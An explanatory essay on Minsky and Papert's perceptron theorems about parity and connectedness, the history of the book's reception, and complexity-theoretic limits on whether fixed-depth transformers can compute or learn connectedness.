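These reductions rely on parity being hard, but connectedness can be hard even when parity is easy. Vilfan (1972), in *The Complexity of Finite Functions*, showed this for "cyclic" perceptrons, which add up their weights in a finite number system. When the system has only the numbers 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0, adding up the black squares gives parity directly, so parity has order 1 and any proof that relies on its difficulty fails. Vilfan proved that connectedness still has no bounded order for these machines.

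### The one topological quantity that local counts can give

A perceptron of fixed order can compute some facts about pieces and holes. The Euler number E of a figure is its number of pieces minus its number of holes. Euler's formula calculates E from counts of black squares, adjacent pairs and solid blocks. Each of these needs a mask of at most four squares, so "E is greater than k" has order at most 4. "E equals k" has order at most 8, because a perceptron can test whether (E − k)² is 0, and squaring at most doubles the number of squares in a mask.

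A predicate is topological if its answer depends only on how the pieces and holes of a figure are arranged, and not on their shape, size or position. According to a theorem in the book, as Liu states it, any topological predicate whose order stays bounded as the grid grows must be a function of the Euler number. Connectedness is not such a function, because a connected figure and a disconnected one can have the same Euler number. A single solid square has E = 1, and so does a solid square beside a ring, which has two pieces and one hole.

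Not every function of E has bounded order. If a figure consists of isolated squares, E is the number of squares, so deciding whether E is odd means computing parity.

The theorem also shows an error in the 1967 paper, where Minsky and Papert wrote that the predicate "the figure is in one piece or contains a hole" has order 2. Two separate solid squares have E = 2 and do not satisfy this predicate. Adding a separate ring leaves E at 2, but the figure now contains a hole and satisfies it. The predicate is therefore not a function of E, so by the theorem its order is unbounded. "E is at most 1" does have bounded order, but it is a different predicate.

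The Euler number distinguishes the two seven-row figures above, since it is 1 for the connected one and 2 for the other. But it fails for some others in the family. A gap row with black squares only at its two ends encloses a hole. A figure with one such row, one empty gap row and one gap row holding a single black square has two pieces and one hole, so E = 1, the same as for the connected figure.

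Vilfan proved a related result for machines that count how often each k-by-k pattern occurs in an image and then apply any rule to the counts, not just a weighted sum and a threshold. The only topological predicates these machines can determine are functions of the Euler number. For example, the outline of a U (one piece, one hole) and the two square outlines from the start (two pieces, two holes) both have E = 0, so no topological predicate these machines can determine distinguishes them.

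### Threshold degree

A weighted sum of masks is a polynomial in the variables x, and its degree is the number of squares in its largest mask. The order of a predicate is therefore the lowest degree of a polynomial that exceeds a threshold exactly when the predicate is true. Complexity theorists call this quantity the threshold degree, and they usually study it for functions of n zeros and ones with no geometry.

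If a function depends only on how many of its inputs are 1, the parity argument gives its exact threshold degree, which is the number of times the answer changes as the number of ones goes from 0 to n. The degree cannot be lower because the averaged polynomial has to cross the threshold at each change, and it need not be higher because a polynomial with one zero at each change has the right signs. An area threshold has one change, "exactly M black squares" has two (if M is neither 0 nor n), and parity has n. Yang credits the result to Aspnes and colleagues and gives a new proof, which assigns a geometric space to each class of functions and examines how the holes in that space change when the class gains another function.

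If two predicates have orders a and b, then "exactly one of them is true" has order at most a + b, because one can subtract each predicate's threshold from its weighted sum, multiply the two results and check whether the product is negative. "Both are true" can have a much higher order. If the grid is divided into three equal parts A, B and C, then "A has more black squares than C" and "B has more black squares than C" each have order 1, but Minsky and Papert claimed that the order of "both are true" grows without limit as the grid grows.

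The difficulty is geometric. Let a, b and c be the numbers of black squares in the three parts. For a fixed c, the pairs (a, b) that should get a yes fill a quarter of the plane whose corner is at a = b = c. The polynomial has to change sign along the two edges of this quarter. But a polynomial that is 0 along half of a straight line is 0 along the whole line, so it would also tend to change sign beyond the corner, where the answer is no on both sides. The polynomial only has to be right at whole numbers, so it can avoid this on a small grid, but a polynomial of fixed degree cannot do so once the grid is large enough. *The And/Or Theorem for Perceptrons* (Bruce and Easdown, 1992) corrected the original proof and obtained a stronger result.

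Alexander Sherstov later constructed two predicates of order 1 on n points whose conjunction has order proportional to n, the highest rate possible. The one-in-a-box predicate, an "and" of several "or"s, has order about the cube root of n on n points. For decades, researchers could not prove a much higher order for any predicate computed by a circuit of fixed depth and reasonable size built from "and" and "or" gates. In 2019 Sherstov and Pei Wu proved that, for any ε > 0, some circuits of this kind compute predicates of order at least about n¹⁻ᵋ.

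## What was the result taken to show, and what did it show?

Minsky and Papert's theorems apply to a machine with one layer of limited features, a weighted sum and a single threshold. Many readers took them as a verdict on all neural networks. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, wrote that it was almost inevitable for the AI field to treat the book as "proof that neural nets were universally bad". A form of this story survives in IISc Connect's *The Perceptron* (2026), a magazine article from the Indian Institute of Science, which gives scientific rivalry as a key reason why the power of AI took nearly half a century to emerge after Rosenblatt's machine. Minsky compared the book to the Necronomicon, the invented book of magic in H. P. Lovecraft's stories, because it was "often cited but never read" (quoted in Liu).

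### Exclusive-or and hidden layers

The best-known misreading is that Minsky and Papert proved that neural networks cannot compute exclusive-or. Their own perceptron can compute it if one feature may depend on two squares, as the three-bar figures showed, so only a perceptron of order 1 cannot. The theorem in the book is about parity, which extends exclusive-or to a whole grid. It shows that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one feature depends on every square.

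Parity is easy for a network with a hidden layer, which is a layer of threshold units between the input and the output unit. For a grid of n squares, the network can use n hidden units. The first unit outputs 1 if at least one square is black, the next if at least two are, and so on up to n. The output unit adds their outputs with weights that alternate between 1 and −1.

| Black squares | Hidden units that output 1 | Weighted sum |
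|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0 |

The sum is 1 for odd totals and 0 for even ones. On an 8 by 8 grid this takes 64 hidden units, whereas a perceptron made of masks needs about 18 quintillion masks. The network does not contradict the theorem, because Minsky and Papert limited how many squares each feature could depend on, and each of these hidden units, though very simple, depends on all 64.

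With more layers, a network can compute the parity of all 64 squares even if each unit has only a few inputs. A small group of units can compute the exclusive-or of two squares. Another group can combine two of those results, and after six rounds of pairing, a single value gives the parity of all 64.

Researchers knew before 1969 that hidden layers let a network compute functions that a single layer cannot. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, cites a 1961 review by J. K. Hawkins that used exclusive-or to illustrate the limits of a single layer and stated that several layers could realise any logical function. Minsky and Papert wrote in their book that "a universal computer could be built entirely out of linear threshold modules". But Hawkins reported that nobody had found general criteria for training the hidden units. The difficulty in 1961 was therefore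 learnability, while the theorems of 1967 and 1969 concern expressivity. Readers who took the theorems as a verdict on all neural networks confused the two.

The difficulty with connectedness was no surprise either. In *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt listed the problems that perceptrons still faced. He called two of them, separating a figure from its background (which he also described as the recognition of unity) and recognising topological relations, "the most baffling impediments" to progress towards abstract thinking. Minsky had written in 1961 that nets with simple random connections "can probably never achieve recognition of such patterns" as figures with two separated parts. Minsky and Papert later proved such a limit for a precisely defined class of machines.

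### What Minsky and Papert said about machines with a hidden layer

Most of *Perceptrons* is about machines without trainable hidden layers, but Minsky and Papert comment on one kind that has them. They named it the Gamba perceptron after Augusto Gamba, an Italian researcher who had built a pattern-recognising machine called PAPA. In their definition, each feature takes a weighted sum of the grid's squares, possibly all of them, and applies a threshold. This would now be called a network with one hidden layer, and the parity network above is an example.

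Rosenblatt's construction with one unit for every possible image is also a Gamba machine, so a Gamba machine with enough units can compute connectedness on any grid. Minsky and Papert conjectured that the number of units needed was "enormous", but they did not prove it. This conjecture is the part of the book that bears most directly on later neural networks.

Minsky and Papert's remark about multilayer machines in general became more famous. They praised the perceptron for its linearity, its learning theorem and its simplicity as a kind of parallel computation, and saw no reason to suppose that these virtues would carry over to machines with many layers. They called it an important research problem to confirm or reject "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and added that someone might yet discover a powerful convergence theorem. Olazaran reads the passage as carefully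 staged rhetoric, with the last remark included to protect them against later discoveries. Read literally, the passage gives an opinion, labelled as such, about whether multilayer machines would yield good theory and a good learning rule. It does not assert any limit on what those machines can compute.

Minsky and Papert were less careful in a 1971 report on MIT's Project MAC, addressed to funding agencies. They wrote that virtually nothing was known about the abilities of Gamba machines, but that they believed such a machine "can do little more than can a low order perceptron". Taken at face value, this is wrong. Parity has the highest order that any predicate can have, yet a Gamba machine computes it with one hidden unit per square. The statement also weakens the defence that only careless readers extended the theorems to multilayer networks, because Minsky and Papert suggested the extension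 themselves.

### The first reviews

The book's first reviewers disagreed less about the mathematics than about its relevance. Allen Newell, a leader of symbolic AI, which builds intelligent programs out of explicit rules and symbols, opened his 1969 review in *Science* with "This is a great book." In a 1972 review for the American Mathematical Society, the mathematician Jan Mycielski called it a "penetrating study of the power of expression of perceptrons", which accurately describes its subject.

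David Block, a Cornell mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that the book's title was "seriously misleading" because Minsky and Papert had studied a severely limited class of machines. Perceptron researchers were more interested in machines with several layers, feedback and connections within a layer. The simple perceptron had encouraged them because it proved that an adaptive network could improve at all. Block wrote that Minsky and Papert had mistaken "a temporary handhold" for the final structure. Twenty years later, Bernard Widrow, who led a neural network group at Stanford, similarly told Olazaran that the book was good mathematics about machines his group had already left behind.

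Block also questioned the choice of predicates. Nobody can see whether the number of dots in a newspaper photograph is even or odd. The cover of *Perceptrons* shows two winding patterns, one connected and one not, and it is almost impossible to tell by eye which is which. If Rosenblatt aimed to model human perception, a machine that failed on such figures might be a better model than one that succeeded.

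This is a fair defense of a theory of what people see at a glance. But people can also tell whether a pattern is connected by tracing it with a finger, and Minsky and Papert showed that a machine can do the same with very little memory. As Liu explains, they designed a robot that walks over the grid and decides whether the figure is connected while remembering at most two positions. On a grid of 100 by 100 squares, two positions take about 27 bits of memory. This small serial machine can do a task that perceptrons of bounded order can't, regardless of how well people do it.

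### Did the book cause the decline of neural network research?

Research on neural networks in the United States shrank sharply around 1970 and revived in the 1980s. Olazaran interviewed many of those involved and reconstructed what happened to the three main groups.

Starting in the early 1960s, Widrow's group at Stanford tried to train networks with two adjustable layers. They found procedures that worked in small experiments, but no general rule. Widrow recalled that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". By the middle of the decade he had moved to adaptive antennas and signal processing, where his learning rule for single units was very successful.

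A Stanford Research Institute group that had built a neural network machine called Minos lost its funding in 1966. Its members turned to robotics and symbolic AI and built the robot Shakey.

Rosenblatt was the only one still working on perceptrons when the book came out. He was building a machine called Tobermory that was meant to see, hear and speak. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research, his main sponsor, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums "well before" the book appeared. Richard O'Brien, a colleague at Cornell, remembered him having several hundred thousand dollars a year, which disappeared after the Mansfield Amendment, a clause in the Pentagon's 1970 budget that required research to have direct military relevance. The two men disagree about how much money Rosenblatt had, but neither blames the book. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

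Given these dates, publication in 1969 cannot have started the decline. Minsky and Papert made the same point in 1988, arguing that research had slowed because nobody could improve on Rosenblatt's learning rule and because perceptrons could not represent the knowledge that some problems require.

There is also evidence for the opposite view. Olazaran notes that many of the book's arguments were well known by the mid-1960s and had affected the field before they appeared in print. Minsky told an interviewer in 1981 that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons and that "our book put a stop to those". He thought the book had been too thorough and had left no easy problems for students. Papert conceded that there had been "some hostility in the energy behind the research", and that part of the motive was to stop money and effort going into misleading applications. Stephen Grossberg,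 who worked on neural networks at MIT from 1967 to 1975, remembered Minsky and Papert's "intellectual indifference and political hostility" towards his results.

Olazaran concludes that the book was the "last push". By 1969 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency supported symbolic AI, which was also closely tied to digital computers, and these were improving quickly. The few remaining perceptron researchers lacked the money and allies to contest the broad interpretation of the book. In 1976 Newell and Herbert Simon could cite the absence of competing hypotheses as evidence for the symbolic approach.

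Olazaran is a sociologist who holds that technical superiority never explains how a scientific dispute ends, so he tends to look for social causes. But his own interviews also point to a technical cause. Widrow gave up because he could not train hidden layers. Most plausibly, this failure and the shift in funding began the decline, and the book's reputation helped prolong it by making a return to neural networks look pointless. This fits Olazaran's observation that neural network research stayed relatively strong in Europe during the 1970s. European researchers could read the same book, but they worked closer to biology and psychology than to AI, so they depended less on the judgement of American AI researchers.

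### The revival and the argument about scale

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a way of calculating how much each weight in every layer contributes to the error, so that gradient descent can adjust them all. They used it to train small networks on problems such as exclusive-or and parity, and concluded that Minsky and Papert's "pessimism about learning in multilayer machines was misplaced". They had found the kind of training method that Hawkins had missed in 1961, but they had no convergence theorem like Rosenblatt's.

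Minsky and Papert answered in a new edition of *Perceptrons* in 1988. They left the theorems as they were, added a prologue and an epilogue, and claimed that little of significance had changed since 1969. In the epilogue, they predicted that gradient descent would fail on large problems because it would get stuck at settings that no small change improves, need extremely large weights, and converge too slowly. They also predicted that no single uniform machine could handle more than a small share of the world's many kinds of problems. In their view, intelligence had to be a collection of different small methods.

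Papert made the case in the same year with a network that had learned exclusive-or after 2,232 presentations, equivalent to 558 rounds of the four possible inputs. Learning to accept only "one, zero" is much easier, and so is learning to accept only "zero, one". The difficulty comes from combining the two. Papert linked this to a theorem in the book, which states that two easy predicates can become arbitrarily hard when one machine must handle both. He argued that the burden of proof lay with anyone who assumed that a new kind of network was free of such difficulties. He also complained that the published demonstrations were all toy-sized and could have run on the computers of 1970.

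The theorem gives less support than Papert suggested. It is about perceptrons of bounded order. The book's example, comparing parts A and B of a grid with part C, is easy with a hidden layer. One unit can test whether A has more black squares than C, another can test B against C, and the output unit can require both, so three threshold units are enough for a grid of any size. Neither this network nor the parity network needs large weights. A multilayer network therefore avoids these particular difficulties of representation. The slow training of the exclusive-or network is evidence of a difficulty in learning, which the book's theorems about order do not cover.

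In *No Harm Intended* (1989), a review of the new edition of *Perceptrons*, Jordan Pollack observed that the research community had treated a small proof as a rather successful attempt to bury the whole idea of neural networks. The proof showed only that local detectors cannot detect a global property such as parity.

Minsky and Papert were wrong to predict that gradient descent would not scale. Researchers now use it to train networks with billions of weights, despite the three obstacles described in the epilogue. The strong form of the claim about uniform machines also looks wrong, since transformers handle both text and images with almost the same design.

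Léon Bottou, a machine learning researcher, has made the most sympathetic modern case for the book. In his foreword to the 2017 reissue of Minsky and Papert's text, he conceded that their work "does not make the perceptron look very good". The summary of his earlier talk, Bottou (2015), in *Perceptrons Revisited*, stresses that a perceptron is a machine and not an algorithm. A perceptron applies all its features to every image at once, whereas an algorithm can decide what to examine next and run for longer on a harder figure. Bottou also finds in the book the theme of building on the work of others, and he connects it with foundation models, large networks that developers train once and then adapt to many tasks. This fits Minsky and Papert's claim in the original introduction that learning at a significant rate "presupposes some significant prior structure", since a network already trained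 on a vast amount of data brings such structure to a new task.

Part of Minsky and Papert's argument is still open. They wanted to know which tasks a given machine learns easily and which it learns slowly or never, and success on one kind of task does not answer that for another. The Game of Life experiments described earlier show that gradient descent can fail to find a solution that a small network can represent. Success on photographs does not show that a network can learn connectedness, since BagNet recognises most photographs but cannot compute connectedness with any weights.

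## Can a transformer compute connectedness at all?

The restrictions in Minsky and Papert's theorems do not apply to a transformer, because its features can depend on the whole image and its later layers can combine the results of earlier ones. The figures that perceptrons fail on are easy for such a network. With the three-bar figures, one attention step can copy the positions of both joins into the vector that collects the answer, and the feed-forward part can then compute their exclusive-or. With the gap rows, one hidden unit per row can detect whether the row has a black square, and one more unit can check that all of these units are on. But a network that handles these two families may still fail on others. The limits that do apply to transformers come from complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem needs as its inputs grow, and they depend on conjectures.

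### Circuits of fixed depth

A circuit is a network of simple gates wired together without loops, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest route from input to output. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a certain number of its inputs are 1. TC0 is the class of yes-or-no problems that threshold circuits can solve with a depth that stays the same however long the input is and with polynomial size, meaning that the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³.

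TC0 contains much of what Minsky and Papert proved hard for perceptrons. The parity network with one hidden layer has depth 2 and n hidden units, so parity is in TC0. Every predicate of bounded order is also in TC0, because a perceptron of order k needs only about nᵏ masks and one weighted vote. Proving that connectedness is not in TC0 would therefore be a much stronger result than proving that its order is unbounded.

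In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) extend their earlier result to show that a fixed-depth transformer can compute only functions in TC0, even if its width grows polynomially with the input length n. They assume that the number of digits in each stored number grows only in proportion to log n. Without such a limit, a single number could hold the entire image.

If a transformer has a fixed number of layers and its numbers have c·log₂ n binary digits, a threshold circuit of fixed depth can compute it. Each number can take only nᶜ different values, so a table of polynomial size can list the product of any two of them, or the result of applying the network's non-linear function to one. The only step in a layer that involves the whole input is the weighted average in attention, which is a sum of n short numbers, and threshold circuits can add those in fixed depth.

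This result concerns how a network must grow as images get larger, so it does not rule out a network that works at one fixed image size. A grid of 224 by 224 squares has finitely many black-and-white figures, and a wide enough network could store the answer for each, as in Rosenblatt's construction. But if a problem lies outside TC0, a network with a fixed number of layers can solve it on larger and larger images only if its width grows faster than any power of the image size.

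### Why connectivity probably lies outside TC0

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges linking some pairs of them. A figure on a grid is a graph whose vertices are the black squares and whose edges link adjacent black squares. The graph connectivity problem is to decide whether a path connects two given vertices of a graph.

The class L, for logarithmic space, contains the problems that a computer can solve with working memory proportional to log n, which is enough to remember a fixed number of positions in the input. Minsky and Papert's robot decides whether a figure is connected while remembering at most two positions, so connectedness on a grid is in L. Omer Reingold later proved the same for connectivity in all undirected graphs, whose edges can be followed in both directions.

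Connectivity is also complete for L, which means a very simple procedure can translate any problem in L into a question about connectivity. The translation makes a vertex for each possible state of the computer, including its memory, and with so little memory the number of states is only polynomial. An edge links each state to the one that follows it, and the computer answers yes exactly when a path runs from its starting state to the state that means yes. If TC0 circuits could compute connectivity, they could therefore solve every problem in L.

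Connectivity remains complete for L even when the graph consists only of separate rings, though under a somewhat more powerful kind of reduction. *Modern Hopfield Networks Require Chain-of-Thought to Solve NC¹-Hard Problems* (2024) cites this result, a 1987 theorem by Cook and McKenzie.

Most complexity theorists believe that some problems in L are not in TC0. *Let Me Think!* (2025) describes this as a common conjecture and uses it to argue that transformers of fixed depth cannot decide connectivity directly. AI systems settled many old problems in 2026, but this conjecture does not seem to be among them. On 25 November the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson listed the latest results, including a proof that VP ≠ VNP (an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP) and the exact exponent of matrix multiplication (Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*). P ≠ NP was still unproved, and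 proving it would not settle whether TC0 equals L, because both classes lie inside P.

The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the website of the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, covers 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science up to 7 October. One shows that random choices do not enlarge L, but none of the titles announces a separation of TC0 from L. A newer result concerns circuits that check a list for repeated entries. According to *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), by the proof-checking project Go Check Yourself, it shows only that a certain kind of network for this task must grow faster than the list. Separating TC0 from L would require showing that fixed-depth circuits need more than any polynomial number of gates. The limit on transformers therefore still appeared to be conditional in early December 2026.

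### Figures on a grid

A problem that is hard for arbitrary graphs may be easier for pictures. An edge in an arbitrary graph can link any two vertices, but a pixel on a grid is adjacent only to the pixels next to it, and two lines cannot cross without merging.

In *Grid Graph Reachability Problems*, Allender, Barrington and colleagues studied whether a path links two given points of an undirected grid. This problem is in L, but nobody had shown that it is complete for L. They proved that it is at least as hard as every problem in NC1, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with depth proportional to log n, and that it is equivalent to finding the winner of a completed game of Hex. In Hex, each player tries to link two opposite sides of a board with a chain of stones.

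TC0 lies inside NC1, which lies inside L. Unless TC0 and NC1 are equal, a transformer of fixed depth cannot decide whether two points of an arbitrarily large picture belong to the same piece. The assumption that TC0 and NC1 differ is stronger than the one needed for general graphs. If TC0 equals NC1 but is smaller than L, the argument for general graphs still holds, but the argument for pictures fails.

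Minsky and Papert asked whether the whole figure is connected, not whether two chosen points are. A short construction shows that this question is also hard for NC1. It starts from the fact, also used by Allender and colleagues, that evaluating a formula made of "and" and "or" is as hard as any problem in NC1, even if every input sits at the same level of nesting. The drawing below represents "a and b". The square marked x is black if a is true, y is black if b is true, and z is black if b is false.

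```
####x####........
#.......#........
#.......####y####
#.......#........
####z####........
```

If a and b are both true, x and y are black and the figure is connected. If b is false, y is white and the right end is cut off. If b is true and a is false, x and z are both white and the left side is cut off. So the figure is in one piece when "a and b" is true, and otherwise in exactly two pieces, with its left and right ends in different ones. Two parallel wires with one variable square each have the same property for "a or b".

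Replacing each variable square with a small drawing of another formula gives a drawing of a larger formula, and the property carries over. The branch with z prevents a stray third piece in the middle when a and b are both false, which would leave any larger drawing disconnected. Each level of nesting multiplies the number of variable squares by at most three. A formula with n inputs has log₂ n levels, so the drawing has at most about n^1.6 variable squares, which is polynomial. A TC0 circuit for connectedness could therefore evaluate every such formula, and TC0 would equal NC1.

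### Doubling the range in every round

A transformer can compute connectivity if its depth may grow slightly with the input. Suppose the network records, for every pair of vertices, whether an edge links them. Vertices i and j are within two steps of each other if some vertex k is within one step of both. Repeating this rule gives all pairs within four steps, then eight, and so on. In a graph of n vertices no shortest path has n or more steps, so log₂ n rounds, rounded up, are enough.

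Merrill and Sabharwal turn this into a transformer with one token for each pair (i, j) and one extra blank token for each triple (i, k, j). Each round uses two layers, whose weights are the same in every round. In the first layer, every triple token attends to the pairs (i, k) and (k, j) and records whether both are yes. In the second, every pair token averages over its triples, and the result is above zero if at least one of them is yes. The network also needs 17 layers at the start, mostly to work out which pair or triple each token stands for, and one at the end to read off the answer.

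The total is 18 + 2 log₂ n layers, with the logarithm rounded up. By this count, 32 layers are enough for any graph of 128 vertices, and 80 layers for 2.1 billion vertices. A graph of 128 vertices also needs 128³, or about 2.1 million, blank tokens.

The construction in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) needs far fewer tokens, only two for each edge. Its depth grows with log D, where D is the graph's diameter, the largest number of steps on a shortest path between two vertices in the same piece. Its width can grow as slowly as any small power of the input length. In exchange, it assumes that a layer can apply any function to each token's vector, whereas a real feed-forward part has a single hidden layer of limited size.

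Other constructions give the same pattern. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that a transformer with k ≥ 3 layers can look 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps ahead as it searches a directed graph, so each further layer doubles the second term. In the simplified transformer of *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026), each layer triples the range.

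Trained networks can come close to these depths on simpler tasks. Sanford and colleagues trained small transformers to follow a chain of links through a sequence of 100 symbols. Networks with four layers did well on chains of up to four links, those with five layers on up to eight, and those with six layers on up to 16, the longest they tried. Their theoretical construction needs the same number of layers.

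Merrill and Sabharwal tested whether width can replace depth. Their networks had to track the running result of a series of rearrangements of five objects, a task as hard as any problem in NC1. They trained each network on 100 million sequences and measured how far into a sequence it stayed at least 95% accurate. Adding about five layers at a fixed width of 512 doubled this length, while doubling the width at a fixed depth of six layers added only about seven rearrangements.

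### One ring or two?

If the conjectures hold, the TC0 argument implies that no fixed depth is enough, but it does not show that the depth must grow as fast as log n. Sanford and colleagues use a conjecture about large networks of computers to derive that stronger bound.

In the model of massively parallel computation, many machines share an input, and each has memory for only a small part of it. In each round, a machine can do any computation on what it holds, and then all the machines exchange messages. The conjecture states that telling a single ring of N vertices from a pair of rings with N/2 vertices each takes a number of rounds proportional to log N. Every vertex in both graphs has exactly two neighbours, so nothing local distinguishes them. The outline of a U and the two square outlines are such a pair drawn on a grid.

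Sanford and colleagues show that such machines can imitate each transformer layer in a fixed number of rounds. One group of machines prepares the query, key and value for each token, another compares each pair of tokens, and a third collects and adds up the results. A transformer that decided connectivity in far fewer than log D layers would therefore give the machines a faster method and refute the conjecture. The argument requires the width times the number of heads to be well below D.

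The conjecture does not carry over to pictures, because it concerns graphs given as a list of edges with arbitrary names for the vertices, whereas each square of a picture comes with its position. Holm and Tětek's *Massively Parallel Computation on Embedded Planar Graphs* (2022) gives an algorithm that uses positions to count the connected pieces of a graph drawn without crossings. It takes a fixed number of rounds, and each machine needs memory for slightly more than n^(2/3) items. Chang and Zheng's *Fully Scalable Massively Parallel Algorithms for Embedded Planar Graphs* (2023) reduces the memory to any small power of n. If the same graphs come without coordinates, the conjecture still implies that counting their pieces takes a logarithmic number of rounds.

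Sanford and colleagues also proved the converse of their simulation, that a transformer can imitate each round of such machines with about one layer. Together with Chang and Zheng's method, this means a fixed depth would be enough to decide whether a figure on a grid is connected if every token could do unlimited computation in each layer. This does not contradict the TC0 limit, which also counts the work done inside each token. Information can cross the image in a few steps, and depth is needed to work out how the pieces join up.

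### Merging a picture block by block

Holm and Tětek's method cuts the drawing into regions and replaces each region by a short summary. A similar method for a ViT shows what a real network would need. Take an image of 224 by 224 black or white squares, cut into 196 patches of 16 by 16. The summary of a block has to contain:

- the colour of each square on the block's border;
- which of the black border squares belong to the same piece within the block;
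- whether the block contains a piece that does not reach the border, and whether it contains more than one.

Nothing else inside the block can affect the answer. When two blocks merge, pieces that touch across the seam become one, and the squares along the seam drop out of the summary unless they lie on the new border. The figure is connected if exactly one piece is left at the end.

These summaries are small. A patch has 60 border squares, whose colours take 60 bits. Pieces inside a block cannot cross, so their links between border squares nest like brackets in a formula, and for a patch another 60 bits are enough to record them. The total is about 120 bits, compared with 256 for the patch itself. Squares on the outer edge of the image have no neighbours beyond them and can be left out, so even the largest summary takes fewer than 600 bits. In ViT-B/16, the standard version with 12 layers,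 each vector has 768 numbers, so the summary fits even if each number stores only one bit.

Merging the 14 by 14 patches in pairs, alternately side by side and one above the other, takes eight levels, so 12 layers would be enough if each merge took one layer. Attention can copy the partner block's summary in one step. The feed-forward part must then work out which pieces now belong together, which is itself a connectivity problem. A line can weave back and forth across the seam many times, and each crossing links two more pieces. A seam of s squares can have up to s/2 separate contacts. If the network follows such a line by doubling, the number of rounds is the base-2 logarithm of the number of contacts, rounded up.

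| Block after the merge, in patches | Seam, in squares | Most contacts | Doubling rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 1 | 16 | 8 | 3 |
| 2 × 2 | 32 | 16 | 4 |
| 4 × 2 | 32 | 16 | 4 |
| 4 × 4 | 64 | 32 | 5 |
| 7 × 4 | 64 | 32 | 5 |
| 7 × 7 | 112 | 56 | 6 |
| 14 × 7 | 112 | 56 | 6 |
| 14 × 14 | 224 | 112 | 7 |

The rounds add up to 40. The network must also compute the links inside each patch before the first merge. A line winding through a 16 by 16 patch can be 135 squares long, so this takes another eight rounds. At one layer per round, the method needs 48 layers, four times as many as ViT-B/16 has and more than the 32 in the largest model that Dosovitskiy and colleagues built.

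A wide enough feed-forward part could do a whole merge in one transformer layer. In ViT-B/16, this part has 3,072 hidden units. It has one hidden layer, like the Gamba perceptron, which Minsky and Papert conjectured would need an enormous number of units to decide connectedness.

Smaller patches do not help much. With 8 by 8 patches, there is less to work out inside each one, but merging takes ten levels instead of eight. There are also four times as many patches, so attention compares 16 times as many pairs.

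The network could save depth by skipping the merges and doubling the range over the whole image at once. There are 364 sides between neighbouring patches, with at most eight contacts on each, so a path can cross from one patch to another at most 2,912 times. Twelve rounds of doubling would therefore be enough after the work inside the patches. But a patch can have up to 30 separate pieces on its border, and the network would have to record how each relates to as many as 5,880 pieces across the image. That takes up to about 176,000 bits per patch, while 768 16-bit numbers hold about 12,000.

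Depth is therefore the tightest constraint for a network that keeps its summaries small, while width is the tightest for one that saves layers by recording every pair. Patch size mainly determines how the work is split within and between patches. These counts are for particular methods and the most winding figures, so they do not rule out a 12-layer network of this width that succeeds. If the pieces of a figure cross each seam only once or twice, each merge takes few rounds, and the computation comes much closer to fitting into 12 layers.

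## Why might training miss a solution that the network can represent?

Even if a network is deep and wide enough to compute connectedness, training still has to find the right weights. Gradient descent can do this only if there is some early sign of which changes to the weights are improvements. A network with random weights computes an arbitrary mixture of its inputs, and training strengthens whichever parts of that mixture already match the right answer slightly more often than chance. Photographs offer many such partial matches. For example, a patch containing whiskers makes "cat" more likely. If no small part of the input carries information about the answer, training has no partial matches to strengthen.

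### Parity on hidden squares

The standard example is a version of parity. Each of n squares is black or white with equal probability, and the answer is yes if an odd number of k particular squares are black. The learner sees only pictures and answers, and is not told which k squares count. Knowing k − 1 of them does not help, because the last one can still turn a yes into a no. A guess that gets most of the relevant squares right therefore does no better than one that gets none.

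The parity network described earlier can represent the function with only k hidden units once it has the right squares. Finding those squares is difficult because there are (n choose k) candidate sets, a number that grows like nᵏ when k is fixed. With 100 squares, there are 161,700 candidates for k = 3 and about 17 trillion for k = 10.

The statistical-query argument, which goes back to Michael Kearns (1998), shows why gradient descent cannot do much better than search through the candidates. In his model, the learner chooses a function of the picture and the answer and receives the function's average over all examples, to within some tolerance τ, but never sees individual examples. Gradient descent is similar because each gradient is an average over examples and is never exact.

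If a white square counts as 1 and a black one as −1, a parity is the product of its squares, with −1 meaning yes. The product of two different parities averages 0 over all pictures, because the squares that belong to only one of them make the product 1 and −1 equally often. Different parities therefore behave like perpendicular directions, so if a function's average square is 1, the squares of its correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1. At most 1/τ² parities can then have a correlation of τ or more with any one query. For all the others, the reply can be the same as if the answers were random, so each query eliminates at most 1/τ² candidates. With τ = 0.01 and 100 squares, the learner needs at least 17 queries for k = 3 and at least 1.7 billion for k = 10.

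*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) reports that learning generally needs at least about nᵏ queries, which corresponds to about nᵏ⁻¹ examples. Other methods are much faster because they treat each example as an equation about which squares count, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Slightly more than n equations are usually enough to identify those squares. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) contrasts such methods with gradient descent with a little noise, which cannot learn parities in polynomial time. Solving the equations works only if the answers are reliable. When some are wrong, researchers believe the problem is hard for every efficient method, according to *Learning through Internalization* (2026).

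The argument shows only that each algorithm fails on some parity, and an algorithm with the right parity built in needs no queries at all. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) closed this gap for networks with one hidden layer in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*. They proved that slightly noisy gradient descent on such a network learns nothing useful about any fixed parity above some minimum size.

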